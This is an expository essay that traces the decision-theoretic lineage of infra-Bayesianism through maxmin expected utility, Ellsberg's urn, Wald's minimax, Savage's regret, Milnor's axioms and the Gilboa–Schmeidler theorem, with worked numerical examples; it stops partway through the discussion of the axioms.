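# Maxmin expected utility, robust control and the decision-theoretic lineage of infra-Bayesianism

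## What problem do these theories share, and what is infra-Bayesianism?

Maxmin expected utility is a rule for making decisions when the probabilities are uncertain. A decision maker who follows it keeps a set of probability distributions instead of one, works out the expected utility of each option under every distribution in the set, and chooses the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. Infra-Bayesianism, which Alexander Appel and Vanessa Kosoy began in 2020, is a mathematical theory of learning and decision with the same rule at its core. They developed it for artificial agents that must act in a world too complicated for them to model. Statisticians, economists, engineers and operations researchers had been building theories of this kind since the 1940s for other purposes.

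### Risk and ambiguity

The standard vocabulary comes from the statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 book, *The Foundations of Statistics*. A *state* is a full description of whatever the decision maker is unsure about. An *act* is a function that assigns an outcome to every state. For instance, buying fire insurance yields a rebuilt house in the states with a fire and the loss of the premium in the others. A *utility function* u turns outcomes into numbers. Given a probability distribution P over the states, the *expected utility* of an act f is the average of u(f(s)) over all states s, weighted by P. Savage proved that people whose preferences among acts satisfy a short list of axioms behave as if they were maximising expected utility for some u and a single P, even when they are given no probabilities. Economists call such people Bayesian and P their subjective probability.

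Whether a reasonable person must have such a P is an older question. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for situations with known or calculable probabilities, such as roulette, and "uncertainty" for the rest. In 1937 John Maynard Keynes's examples of uncertainty included the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead. Decision theorists now mostly speak of *ambiguity*, or Knightian uncertainty, meaning uncertainty that the decision maker does not reduce to a single probability distribution.

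*Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, a survey by Gilboa and Marinacci (2011), describes John, a seventy-year-old smoker. Five online calculators' estimates of his chance of heart disease over the next ten years range from 25% to 53%, although all five use the same medical data. He can satisfy Savage's axioms by adopting 25%, 53% or some average, and the axioms give him no reason to prefer one of these to another.

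### Ellsberg's urn

Ambiguity also affects people's choices. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described a class of decisions in which many sensible people violate Savage's axioms and, on reflection, see no reason to conform. His best-known example uses an urn with 90 balls, of which 30 are red and 60 are black or yellow in an undisclosed proportion. Someone draws one ball, and a bet yields 1 unit of utility if it wins and 0 if it loses. If black has probability q, yellow has probability 2/3 − q.

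| Bet wins on | Expected utility | Lowest value for q between 0 and 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| black | q | 0 (at q = 0) |
| red or yellow | 1 − q | 1/3 (at q = 2/3) |
| black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Most people would rather bet on red than on black, and would rather bet on black or yellow than on red or yellow. No single probability distribution fits both choices, because the first requires P(red) > P(black), while the second requires P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), and hence P(black) > P(red). These choices violate Savage's Sure-Thing Principle, which says that a payoff two acts have in common should not affect their ranking. The second pair of bets differs from the first only in that yellow now wins in both. Gilboa and Marinacci report that experiments have confirmed the pattern. Ellsberg listed Savage himself among the people who violated the axioms when he tried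 such bets on them.

Suppose now that the bettor declines to pick a value of q and keeps every distribution with P(red) = 1/3 and P(black) anywhere between 0 and 2/3. This collection is a *credal set*, which means a nonempty, closed, convex set of probability distributions. Convexity requires that every weighted average of two members is itself a member. Closedness requires that the set include its own boundary, so that the worst case is a member of the set and not merely a limit. The *lower expectation* of a function f over a credal set C is the smallest expected value that f takes there:

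lower expectation of f = min over P in C of E_P[f]

The last column of the table lists the lower expectations of the four bets, and the *maximin rule* is to choose the act whose lower expectation is highest. It favours red over black, by 1/3 to 0, and black or yellow over red or yellow, by 2/3 to 1/3, which is the popular pattern. The rule can produce this pattern because the worst distribution changes with the bet. An urn without black balls is worst for a bet on black, and an urn with sixty is worst for a bet on red or yellow. For the same reason, lower expectations need not add up. Black and yellow each have a lower expectation of 0, while black or yellow has 2/3. The bettor need not be wholly ignorant about the sixty balls, since any interval for q with 1/3 strictly inside it leads to the same two choices.

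In her master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) points out that an arbitrary set of distributions and its closed convex hull give every act the same worst-case expected utility, so considering only closed convex sets doesn't change any decisions. She also notes that tossing a coin to choose between acts can beat the best fixed choice under the maximin rule, which never happens in Bayesian theory. In Ellsberg's urn, a bettor who tosses a fair coin to choose between black and yellow has an expected utility of q/2 + (2/3 − q)/2 = 1/3 whatever the probability q of black, while either bet alone has a worst-case expected utility of 0.

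Mathematically, this is a two-player zero-sum game. The decision maker picks an act, and an imagined opponent, *nature*, replies with the worst distribution in the set. Infra-Bayesian texts call this opponent Murphy. Kosoy notes that no real adversary need exist, because the opponent only represents an aversion to the part of the uncertainty that has no probabilities.

A Bayesian can object that black and yellow are symmetric, so the bettor should assign 1/3 to each of the three colours and be indifferent within both pairs. Gilboa and Marinacci find this argument tempting for urns but useless almost everywhere else. They argue that in most real decisions, people know too much to appeal to symmetry and too little to single out one distribution. For example, four degrees of global warming and no warming are not symmetric alternatives. This seems right, but it only supports using a set of distributions.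 Judging acts by the worst member of the set, as the maximin rule does, needs a separate argument. The rule does not fit people who like ambiguous bets. Even the cautious majority, as Ellsberg describes them, do not expect the worst; they only give bad outcomes somewhat more weight than their best estimates would. The case for the maximin rule rests largely on a 1989 theorem by Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, who derived it from axioms about preference.

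### A learner smaller than its world

Infra-Bayesianism began with a problem in Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses, each a complete probabilistic description of its environment, and a *prior*, which gives each hypothesis a weight. Observations shift weight towards the hypotheses that predicted them. The guarantees for this procedure mostly depend on *realizability*, the assumption that the true environment is one of the learner's hypotheses. If the true environment has positive weight in the prior, however small, then by a theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins the learner's predictions converge to the right ones, at least along the course of action it follows. Otherwise, the predictions may never converge to the right ones.

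Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, shows how badly a Bayesian learner's forecasts can go wrong when its assumptions are false. The learner believes it is watching a coin of unknown bias and starts with all biases equally likely. Its probability for heads on the next toss is then (heads so far + 1)/(tosses so far + 2). If the coin in fact alternates strictly between heads and tails, the forecast settles near 1/2, which is crude but tolerable. Suppose instead that the results come in runs of doubling length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on. After seven tosses the learner gives heads a probability of 2/3, just as eight tails begin. After fifteen it gives tails a probability of 11/17, just as sixteen heads begin, and the errors last longer with every run.

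Adding the doubling pattern to this learner's list would repair it, but no number of additions would be enough for an agent in the real world. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (Diffractor and Vanessa, 2020; Diffractor is Appel's pen name), the founding text, starts from this problem. A learner can work only with hypotheses that are easier to compute than the learner itself. The world contains the learner, and may contain other agents more complex still, so the true world cannot be on the list.

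Games illustrate the difficulty. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) imagine Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other plays some strategy from a class H. A strategy that does well against everything in H may lie outside H. In that case, if Alice's strategy is in H, Bob's must be outside it, so at least one of them faces an opponent their hypotheses don't include. Finding a natural and general class that contains its own learner is still an open problem.

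The step from "hard to compute" to "not on the list" is open to challenge. A comment under Gelb's post describes a learner that must decide whether an unknown function reports the size of the largest clique in a graph (a group of points that are all linked) or the largest independent set (a group with no links). Both are infeasible to compute in general, but the learner can tell the functions apart with one query. On a graph with every possible link, the clique function returns the number of points and the independent-set function returns 1. So a learner can sometimes identify a truth that it could not simulate. The reply was that such cases are contrived, and that no hypothesis class that people could write down and a machine could learn will include an exact description of the universe. This is hard to dispute as a claim about agents in the open world, although it is a judgement of plausibility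 rather than a theorem.

### Hypotheses that leave things open

Infra-Bayesianism addresses this by allowing hypotheses that describe only part of the world. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI alignment research, Kosoy used the example of a world that consists of an endless sequence of bits. One hypothesis might be that every even-numbered bit is 0, leaving the odd-numbered bits unspecified. As a credal set, it contains every distribution that gives probability 1 to zeros in the even places. A bet that the next even bit is 0 has a lower expectation equal to its full prize, while a bet on either value of an odd bit has a lower expectation of zero. The agent is in the same position as Ellsberg's bettor, who knows how many balls are red but not how the rest are divided between the other colors. It can exploit the pattern in the even bits without modeling the odd bits, which may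 even be uncomputable.

Daniel Filan, the host, asked why a Bayesian could not spread a prior over all the distributions in the set. Kosoy answered that the average of those distributions is itself a single distribution, so it assigns definite probabilities to the odd bits too. Any distribution the agent can compute also has limited complexity, so a Bayesian agent is certain, before it has seen anything, that the whole world is simple.

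The infra-Bayesian agent does keep a prior, but over credal sets. If hypothesis i is the set C_i and has weight w_i, the agent values a policy (a plan that fixes its action after every possible history) at

w_1 · min over P in C_1 of E_P[reward] + w_2 · min over P in C_2 of E_P[reward] + …

and picks the policy with the highest total. Ordinary averaging operates between hypotheses and the worst case operates inside each. When every C_i has a single member, this is Bayesian decision theory again. The complete theory makes the set depend on the policy, and replaces distributions by a-measures, pairs of a measure and an added constant, so that the agent can update on evidence without abandoning its earlier plan.

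Gelb gives a betting example in which the change of hypothesis alters the decision. Two unrelated yes-or-no questions are each equally likely to have the answer yes or no. Omega, an excellent predictor of people, chooses which one to ask a bettor. The bettor wins 1.1 for a right answer, loses 1 for a wrong one, and may decline to bet. Under any single joint distribution over the true answers and Omega's choice, either yes or no has at least a 1/2 probability of being the right answer to the question asked. A Bayesian therefore expects to gain at least 0.05, and bets. But Omega foresees his replies and asks a question he will get wrong whenever there is one. This happens three times in four, so he loses 0.475 a round on average. An agent whose credal set contains every joint distribution with the stated odds finds that each way of betting has a negative expected payoff in the worst case, and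 declines. The only other way for the Bayesian to avoid the loss is to suppose that his reply influences the true answer.

The theory still assumes realizability, but in a weaker form. The true environment must lie inside one of the credal sets, whereas before it had to coincide with one of the distributions. Kosoy and Pathak similarly describe a class that still contains a true hypothesis, though each hypothesis only partially specifies the environment. The guarantee is also weaker, because the learner competes with the best worst-case value it could secure if it knew the right set, not with the best result the actual environment allowed.

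### What Kosoy took from earlier work

Diffractor (Appel) and Vanessa Kosoy credit Kosoy with almost all of the ideas and theorems, and Appel with the writing and the fleshed-out proofs, after five months of joint work. They open by presenting the theory as built on "imprecise probability", the established name for the study of credal sets and lower expectations. Kosoy said on AXRP that she had not invented the theory from scratch and had probably picked up the general notion, but that when she had the idea, "I did not really read much about imprecise probability". She thought the main novelty was the connection with reinforcement learning, the theory of agents that learn by acting and collecting rewards, though she said she and Appel had also generalised the credal sets.

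Later infra-Bayesian papers cite more of the earlier work. Kosoy and Pathak credit the philosopher Isaac Levi with the term "credal set" and Peter Walley with a general theory of such sets, and they cite an axiomatic basis for the worst-case rule. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first proof-of-concept agent of this type and compares it with the robust Markov decision processes of Garud Iyengar and of Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, in which an agent plans against the worst of several possible transition models. These later citations do not show where the ideas came from, and Kosoy's account makes independent rediscovery likely at many points. Only a comparison of the definitions and theorems can settle how much the theories overlap.

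The other founders worked mostly separately. Abraham Wald wrote for statisticians and Herbert Scarf for inventory managers. Philippe Artzner and colleagues wanted to measure financial risk, and Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought methods from control engineering into macroeconomics. Several of them, including Wald, minimise the largest expected loss. Treating losses as negative rewards turns this into the maximin rule, and the table uses rewards throughout.

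| Field | Founding or standard work | Uncertain object | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | Wald, 1950 | The distribution that generates the data | Highest worst-case expected reward |
| Operations research | Scarf, 1958 | Demand with known mean and variance | Highest worst-case expected profit |
| Imprecise probability | Levi, 1980; Walley, 1991 | A credal set, or the lower expectations it yields | Buy a gamble below its lower expectation |
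| Economics | Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989 | A set of priors over states | Maxmin expected utility |
| Finance | Artzner and colleagues, 1999 | A set of distributions over market outcomes | Hold enough capital for the worst expected result |
| Robust control in macroeconomics | Hansen and Sargent, 2001 | Models close to a reference model | Best worst case, with a penalty on distance from the reference |
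| Robust Markov decision processes | Iyengar, 2005; Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005 | Transition probabilities | Policy with the highest worst-case expected total reward |
| Infra-Bayesianism | Appel and Kosoy, 2020 | A set of distributions over histories for each policy | Policy with the highest prior-weighted worst case |

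## Where did the idea of choosing against an adversarial nature come from?

The maximin rule entered statistics through the mathematician Abraham Wald. In 1939, when statisticians had separate theories for estimating unknown quantities and testing hypotheses, Wald published a paper that treated both as the problem of choosing an act whose consequences depend on an unknown probability distribution. Harold Freeman, in the International Encyclopedia of the Social Sciences' *Abraham Wald* (2008), traces Wald's use of the worst-case rule to that paper. He also reports disagreement over how much John von Neumann's 1928 paper on games influenced the rule.

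### Wald's decision problem

Giocoli (2011), in *From Wald to Savage*, describes a model with four parts: the available acts, the possible states of the world, a loss for each act in each state, and an experiment whose results depend on the true state. A *decision rule* assigns an act to every possible result of the experiment.

Wald worked on munitions testing during the war, so a fitting example is a naval officer who must accept or reject a batch of shells. Accepting gives a loss of 0 if the batch is sound and 4 if it is faulty. Rejecting gives a loss of 3 if it is sound and 1 if it is faulty. The officer may first fire one shell, which goes off with probability 0.9 if the batch is sound and 0.4 if it is faulty. One decision rule is to accept if the shell goes off and reject otherwise. Its expected loss is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 for a sound batch and 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2 for a faulty one. These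 expected losses, one for each state, make up the rule's *risk function*.

Risk functions alone rarely settle the choice, because different rules do better in different states. Averaging over the states with a prior would settle it, but Wald did not want the solution to depend on having a prior. According to Giocoli, he rejected Bayesianism as a philosophy of probability and used priors only to help prove theorems. He proposed *minimax*, the loss form of the maximin rule, which selects the rule whose largest expected loss is smallest. The table applies it, in rewards, to an officer who has no shell to spare for a test.

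| | Sound batch | Faulty batch | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| Reject | −3 | −1 | −3 |
| Accept with probability 1/3, otherwise reject | −2 | −2 | −2 |

The best unmixed act is to reject, which limits the officer's loss to 3. Accepting with probability 1/3 lowers the expected loss to 2 in both states. The expected loss would exceed 2 for a faulty batch if the officer accepted more often, and for a sound batch if the officer accepted less often.

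### Nature as a player

After von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* in 1944, Wald recast his problem as a two-player zero-sum game. Nature chooses the state, the statistician chooses the decision rule, and the statistician's loss is nature's gain. Wald conceded that nature can hardly want to harm the statistician, but he thought it not unreasonable for the statistician to act as if it did, since the statistician doesn't know what nature has chosen. Either player may randomise, and nature's mixed strategy is a prior over the states (*Statistical game*, Encyclopedia of Mathematics).

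Von Neumann's minimax theorem then applies. Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2022), in *Statistical minimax theorems via nonstandard analysis*, give the version for finitely many states. In rewards, it is

max over rules δ of min over states θ of r(θ, δ) = min over priors π of max over rules δ of r(π, δ)

where r(θ, δ) is the expected reward of rule δ in state θ, r(π, δ) is its average under the prior π, and the rules include randomised ones. A prior that attains the minimum on the right is *least favourable*: a statistician who knew it would have the least to gain from knowing it.

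In the shell example, if π is the probability that the batch is sound, accepting has an expected reward of −4(1 − π) and rejecting has −3π − (1 − π) = −1 − 2π. Both equal −2 at π = 1/2. At any other π, one of them exceeds −2, so 1/2 is the least favourable prior and both sides of the equation are −2. Under that prior, every mix of accepting and rejecting has the same expected reward, so an officer who accepts with probability 1/3 does as well as possible, but so does one who always accepts. The prior alone therefore does not determine the mix of 1/3, which comes from comparing the two states.

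Without randomised rules, the equation fails, because the left side is −3 and the right side is still −2. With infinitely many states, it can fail even when both players randomise. Duanmu and colleagues repeat a textbook example in which nature and the statistician each name one of the numbers 1, 1/2, 1/3, and so on, and the player with the smaller number wins 1 from the other. If one player commits to a distribution, the other can pick a number that is almost certain to be smaller, so the player who moves second can expect to win nearly 1. The equation does hold if the set of states is compact (for sets of real numbers, closed and bounded) and expected losses vary continuously with the state.

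### Rules that no other rule dominates

One rule *dominates* another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. A rule is *admissible* if no other rule dominates it. Wald's *complete class theorems* connect admissibility with priors. In the simplest case, with finitely many states and finite losses, every admissible rule is optimal for some prior (Duanmu and Roy, 2016, *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*). Conversely, any rule that is optimal for a prior giving every state positive probability is admissible.

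*Bayes with No Shame* (2026) gives the geometric argument in terms of losses. Here, each rule is a point whose coordinates are its expected rewards in the different states. Randomising between two rules gives the points on the line between them, so the set of points is convex. An admissible rule lies on the upper boundary of this set, where a flat surface can touch the set without cutting through it. The coefficients of that surface, scaled to add up to one, are the prior. For the shells, the points (0, −4) and (−3, −1) lie on the line x + y = −4, whose equal coefficients give the prior 1/2.

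For infinitely many states, Wald needed stronger conditions. In Duanmu and Roy's statement of his 1947 result, the states form a compact subset of Euclidean space, the losses and the probability densities of the data are continuous, the set of acts is compact in a matching sense, and every prior has a unique best rule. Then for any rule, some Bayesian rule does at least as well in every state. Some familiar problems do not meet these conditions. The sample average is an admissible estimate of the mean of a normal distribution, but it is not optimal for any prior, only a limit of estimates that are optimal for wider and wider priors. *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald 1949) drops compactness as a condition for the existence of minimax solutions, because even the normal distributions with variance 1 do not form a compact set.

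Infra-Bayesianism has an analogue. Appel and Kosoy (2020), in *Belief Functions And Decision Theory*, consider finitely many states, observations and acts, and a deterministic policy π that no other deterministic policy dominates. They prove that some infradistribution, the theory's generalisation of a probability distribution, ranks π strictly above every policy with different payoffs. If f_π(s) is the expected payoff of π in state s, they score a policy with payoffs f by

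min over states s of [f(s) − f_π(s)]

The policy π scores 0. Any policy with different payoffs does worse than π in some state, so it scores less than 0. Adding a constant turns this score into an infradistribution without changing the ranking.

A small example shows how far this goes beyond Wald. Policy X pays 0.5 in state 1 and 0.1 in state 2, Y pays 1 and 0, and Z pays 0.4 and 0.2. None dominates another. But choosing Y with probability 0.4 and Z with probability 0.6 yields 0.64 and 0.12, which is better than X in both states, so X is not optimal for any prior. No credal set makes X optimal either. All three policies pay more in state 1, so the worst distribution for each is the one with the lowest probability of state 1, l. X does at least as well as Y only if l is at most 1/6, and at least as well as Z only if l is at least 1/2. Appel and Kosoy's score gives X 0 and the other two −0.1.

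The analogue covers more policies than Wald's theorem partly because its condition on them is weaker. It can justify X even though randomising between Y and Z would be better in every state. The infradistribution also takes its constants from the payoffs of the policy it is supposed to justify, which makes it hard to regard as a belief about the world. The Complete Class Conjecture, a stronger statement, is that an infradistribution can reproduce any ranking of all the policies in which a policy is ranked above π whenever it does at least as well in every state as some mixture of policies ranked above π. Appel and Kosoy sketched a proof but could not verify one of the conditions it requires.

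### Savage's regret and Milnor's axioms

In 1951 Savage reviewed Wald's theory and objected that the maximin rule, applied to income, is too pessimistic to allow learning from evidence. Suppose an investment gains 10 in a good state and loses 1 in a bad one, while declining it yields 0 in both. An investor who follows the maximin rule declines. Suppose the investor is then offered a free test that identifies the state correctly 99% of the time. Investing only when the test is favourable has an expected reward of 9.9 in the good state and −0.01 in the bad one. The worst case is still below 0, so the investor ignores the test and declines.

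Savage's remedy was to judge acts by their *regret*. *Decision-making with belief functions* (Denœux, 2017) defines the regret of an act in a state as the difference between the best reward available in that state and the act's own reward. The minimax regret rule chooses the act whose largest regret is smallest. Relying on the test has a largest regret of 0.1, whereas any policy that ignores the test has a largest regret of at least 10/11. For the shells, accepting has regrets of 0 and 3, and rejecting has regrets of 3 and 0, so the rule accepts with probability 1/2 instead of Wald's 1/3. Wald's rule and Savage's agree whenever the best act in every state has zero loss, as in the hypothesis tests where Wald assigned 0 to a correct decision and 1 to a wrong one. They can differ when some states are bad whatever the decision maker does.

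Appel and Kosoy's score is itself a regret with its sign reversed, measured from the favoured policy instead of from the best act in each state. Replacing f_π(s) by the highest payoff available in state s turns it into Savage's rule, so an infradistribution can represent that rule too, as long as the list of acts stays fixed. (The regret in infra-Bayesian learning theory is a different quantity, a shortfall from the best worst-case value under an unknown hypothesis.)

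The condition about a fixed list matters because adding an option can change how often the regret rule accepts, even if the rule never chooses that option. Suppose the officer can also demand a replacement from the manufacturer, with a reward of 0 if the batch is faulty and −12 if it is sound. The best reward for a faulty batch rises from −1 to 0. Accepting now has a regret of 0 for a sound batch and 4 for a faulty one, while rejecting has regrets of 3 and 1. The regret rule now accepts with probability 1/3 and otherwise rejects.

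John Milnor's 1954 paper "Games Against Nature" organized such complaints by comparing four rules for ranking acts when nothing is known about the states. The Laplace rule averages an act's rewards over the states with equal weights. Leonid Hurwicz's rule takes a weighted average of the act's worst and best rewards. The other two are Wald's and Savage's. All four rank every pair of acts consistently, do not depend on how acts and states are labeled, and rank one act above another if it is better in every state. They differ in which other axioms they satisfy.

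| Axiom | Laplace | Wald | Hurwicz | Savage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a new act does not change the ranking of the old ones | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Adding the same amount to every act's reward in one state does not change the ranking | yes | no | no | yes |
| Listing a state twice does not change the ranking | no | yes | yes | yes |
| An equal mixture of two equally good acts is at least as good as either | yes | yes | no | yes |

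Milnor proved that Wald's rule is the only one that satisfies the shared axioms, a continuity axiom, and the three axioms marked "yes" for it in the table. He also showed that no rule satisfies all the axioms. The Laplace rule is the only one that meets the shared axioms and is unaffected by new acts or by a bonus in one state. But it ranks accepting and rejecting the shells equally, at −2, and listing "faulty powder" and "faulty casing" as separate states changes the averages to −8/3 for accepting and −5/3 for rejecting, so rejecting ranks higher.

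Under Wald's rule, a bonus that does not depend on the act can change which act is better. If the navy paid the officer 4 whenever the batch was faulty, whatever the decision, accepting would have a worst case of 0 and rejecting would still have a worst case of −3. The better unmixed act would switch from rejecting to accepting. This is a serious defect if the bonus is irrelevant to the choice, as it seems to be. Savage's rule avoids it, but only by letting the choice depend on available acts that nobody would take.

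### From no prior to a set of priors

Milnor's requirement that labels not matter makes all states interchangeable, which is reasonable only for someone who knows nothing about them. An officer usually knows something about the manufacturer. The *Gamma-minimax* rule, which *Gamma-Minimax Wavelet Shrinkage with Three-Point Priors* (2022) credits to Herbert Robbins in 1951, lets the decision maker state a set Γ of plausible priors. In rewards, it chooses the decision rule δ with the highest value of

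min over π in Γ of r(π, δ)

If Γ contains only one prior, the rule is Bayesian decision theory. If Γ contains every prior, it is Wald's rule, because a prior can put all its weight on the worst state, and no average over states can be lower than the utility in the worst state. Wald was therefore already taking the worst case over a credal set, the largest one possible.

Suppose the officer puts the probability of a sound batch between 0.6 and 0.9. The worst-case expected reward is then −1.6 for accepting, at 0.6, and −2.8 for rejecting, at 0.9. No mix beats accepting outright. The least favourable prior in Γ is 0.6, the one closest to 1/2. If the officer widens the range to 0.3–0.9, it includes 1/2, and the best choice is again Wald's mix of 1/3. A little information about the states may therefore not change the best choice, if it leaves the least favourable prior in the set.

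Gamma-minimax has the same form as the later theories. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) combines each prior in Γ with the known probabilities of the data in each state to get a set of joint distributions over states and data. The rule maximises the lower expectation of reward over that set, as in maxmin expected utility. The infra-Bayesian value of a policy is a sum of worst cases with prior weights w_i, and it also fits this form when each hypothesis is a credal set that does not depend on the policy. Since nature chooses separately within each hypothesis, the sum equals a single minimum over all mixtures w_1P_1 + w_2P_2 + …, with each P_i taken from its own set C_i. This is a Gamma-minimax problem in which the decision maker knows the probability w_i of each group of states, but knows only that the distribution within the group lies in C_i.

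Statisticians also met a difficulty that infra-Bayesianism would later face. A Bayesian with a single prior will act the same way whether they choose a complete rule before seeing the data or wait for the data and then update. With a set of priors, as *Partially Identified Ambiguity* points out, the two procedures can lead to different acts.

### Raiffa's coin

Howard Raiffa used randomisation in 1961 to argue against Ellsberg. *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (2023) describes an experiment based on his argument. A bet on white wins with a known probability of 49%, while bets on green and on yellow depend on an urn of unknown composition. Many people choose white. Raiffa's alternative is to toss a fair coin and bet on green after heads or yellow after tails. The coin removes the ambiguity, as with black and yellow in Ellsberg's urn, because the chance of winning is 1/2 whatever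 the probability of green. That is higher than the 49% chance of winning with white.

The figure of 1/2 comes from averaging over the coin first and looking for the worst q afterwards. That is correct if nature must fix the urn before the coin lands, because the same q then applies after heads and after tails. If nature could wait for the coin, it would choose q = 0 after heads and q = 1 after tails, and the bettor would never win:

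min over q of [q/2 + (1 − q)/2] = 1/2, but (1/2) · min over q of q + (1/2) · min over q of (1 − q) = 0

The officer's mix depends on the same assumption. Against a nature that sees the coin, accepting with probability 1/3 has an expected reward of (1/3)(−4) + (2/3)(−3) = −10/3, which is worse than always rejecting.

In a real experiment someone fills the urn before the toss, which supports Raiffa's argument. But once the coin has landed heads, the bettor holds an ordinary ambiguous bet on green. If the bettor now judges that bet by its worst case, white looks better again. *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* notes that such a bettor would want to keep tossing the coin and might end up betting on white. The hedge works for people who can commit to the result of the toss, or who continue to judge the plan as they did before the toss.

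Economists still disagree about whether a coin tossed in the head has this power. *Ambiguous Contracts* (2023) describes a reply to Raiffa by Sophie Bade, in which people do not revise their beliefs after a signal unrelated to their environment, such as a coin toss, so green is as ambiguous after heads as it was before. In the paper's own model, an employer can use a contract to exploit a worker's aversion to ambiguity only if the worker cannot randomise. *Randomization and ambiguity perception* (2025) distinguishes between randomising before and after the state is settled. Randomising afterwards evens out payoffs across states, which is why economists usually expect ambiguity-averse people to like it. In the paper's model, randomising beforehand does not have this effect, and people dislike it because it makes more ambiguous events relevant to their payoff.

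Infra-Bayesianism fixes the order of moves differently. Murphy sees the agent's policy and then picks the environment, and Diffractor and Vanessa allow only deterministic policies. An agent that wants to randomise must use a random number generator, which they treat as part of the environment. The agent acts by choosing the generator's input and then responds to its output. One reason they give is that the infinite-reward version of their device for handling environments that predict the agent's policy fails with probabilistic policies. The other is that a probabilistic policy presupposes a source of random bits that nothing else in the world can observe or influence except through the agent's acts. This may not hold, since a tiny robot might have only a fast, predictable generator, and a strong magnetic field might bias a better one.

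This makes the value of Raiffa's coin depend on the hypothesis. If the coin is fair and independent of the ball in every distribution in the agent's credal set, betting by the coin wins with probability 1/2 in the worst case, as Raiffa calculated. If the only requirement is that the coin be fair, the set also contains a distribution in which heads always comes with a yellow ball and tails with a green one, and the worst-case probability of winning is 0. If the coin is independent of the ball but its probability of heads can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, the worst case is 0.4. Wald's theory assumes that the statistician has a private, perfect randomiser, and the minimax theorem relies on this assumption. An infra-Bayesian agent has to include the randomiser's reliability in its hypotheses about the world, which suits an agent whose hardware others can inspect or tamper with.

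## Which axioms make a decision maker behave as if maximising a worst-case expectation?

Wald started with the maximin rule and studied its consequences, whereas Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler started with conditions on a person's preferences among acts. They proved that anyone who meets these conditions behaves as if maximising a lower expectation over some set of priors. The result appeared in a 1986 working paper, *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, and in a 1989 journal version, *Maxmin expected utility*. Unlike Milnor's axioms, theirs do not treat all states as interchangeable, so the set of priors can express partial knowledge, such as the number of red balls in Ellsberg's urn.

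### The setting and the axioms

The setting comes from a 1963 paper by Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann. A *lottery* is a probability distribution over finitely many outcomes, with known odds, as in roulette. An *act* assigns a lottery to each state, whereas Savage's acts assign an outcome. A *constant act* assigns the same lottery to every state. Because acts yield lotteries, they can be mixed. For α between 0 and 1, the mixture αf + (1 − α)g yields, in each state s, the lottery f(s) with probability α and the lottery g(s) otherwise. An equal mixture of a bet on black and a bet on yellow gives a one-half chance of the prize if the ball is black or yellow, and none if it is red. The lottery is run after the state is determined, so mixing acts provides the hedge that Raiffa claimed for his coin.

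In the table, f ≿ g means the decision maker finds f at least as good as g, f ≻ g means they find f strictly better, and f ~ g means they find the two equally good.

| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Weak order | f ≿ g or g ≿ f; if f ≿ g and g ≿ h, then f ≿ h | The decision maker can rank any two acts, and the rankings are consistent |
| Certainty-independence | For constant h: f ≻ g exactly when αf + (1 − α)h ≻ αg + (1 − α)h | Mixing both acts with the same lottery does not change their ranking |
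| Continuity | If f ≻ g ≻ h, then αf + (1 − α)h ≻ g ≻ βf + (1 − β)h for some α and β strictly between 0 and 1 | No act is infinitely better or worse than another |
| Monotonicity | If f(s) ≿ g(s) in every state s, then f ≿ g | An act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall |
| Uncertainty aversion | If f ~ g, then αf + (1 − α)g ≿ f | Mixing two equally good acts never makes things worse |
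| Non-degeneracy | f ≻ g for some f and g | The decision maker is not indifferent to everything |

The theorem states that preferences satisfy the first five axioms exactly when there are a utility function u and a credal set C such that, for all acts f and g,

f ≿ g exactly when min over P in C of E_P[u(f)] ≥ min over P in C of E_P[u(g)]

where u of a lottery is its expected utility. The preferences determine u up to the choice of a zero and a unit, as with temperature scales. They determine C uniquely if non-degeneracy also holds. Without it, u is constant and every set fits equally well.

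The theorem requires the distributions in C to be only finitely additive, but Gilboa and Marinacci report a further continuity condition that makes them all countably additive, as in standard probability theory. The axioms also rely on lotteries with given odds. *Maxmin Expected Utility*, a 2000 paper by Ramon Casadesus-Masanell, Peter Klibanoff and Emre Ozdenoren, derives the rule without them in a setting close to Savage's, but requires more structure on the set of prizes.

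### Testing the axioms on the urn

Anscombe and Aumann's version of the Bayesian theory has a stronger axiom, *independence*, which says that mixing two acts with any third act leaves their ranking unchanged. Ellsberg's bettors violate it. Suppose we mix each of the bets on red and black half and half with the bet on yellow. The red mixture gives a half chance of the prize if the ball is red or yellow, so it is equivalent to the bet on "red or yellow" mixed half and half with getting nothing. Likewise, the black mixture is equivalent to the bet on "black or yellow" mixed half and half with getting nothing. Independence therefore requires someone who prefers red to black to prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow", but most people prefer the opposite.

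Certainty-independence blocks one step of this argument. Getting nothing is a constant act, so mixing it in or removing it still leaves the ranking unchanged. The bet on yellow is not constant, and mixing with it can change the ranking. If the probability of black can be anything from 0 to 2/3, mixing with yellow reduces the lower expectation of the bet on red from 1/3 to 1/6 and raises that of the bet on black from 0 to 1/3. Among the sixty balls of unknown colour, yellow pays exactly when black does not, so it hedges the bet on black but only adds ambiguity to the bet on red.

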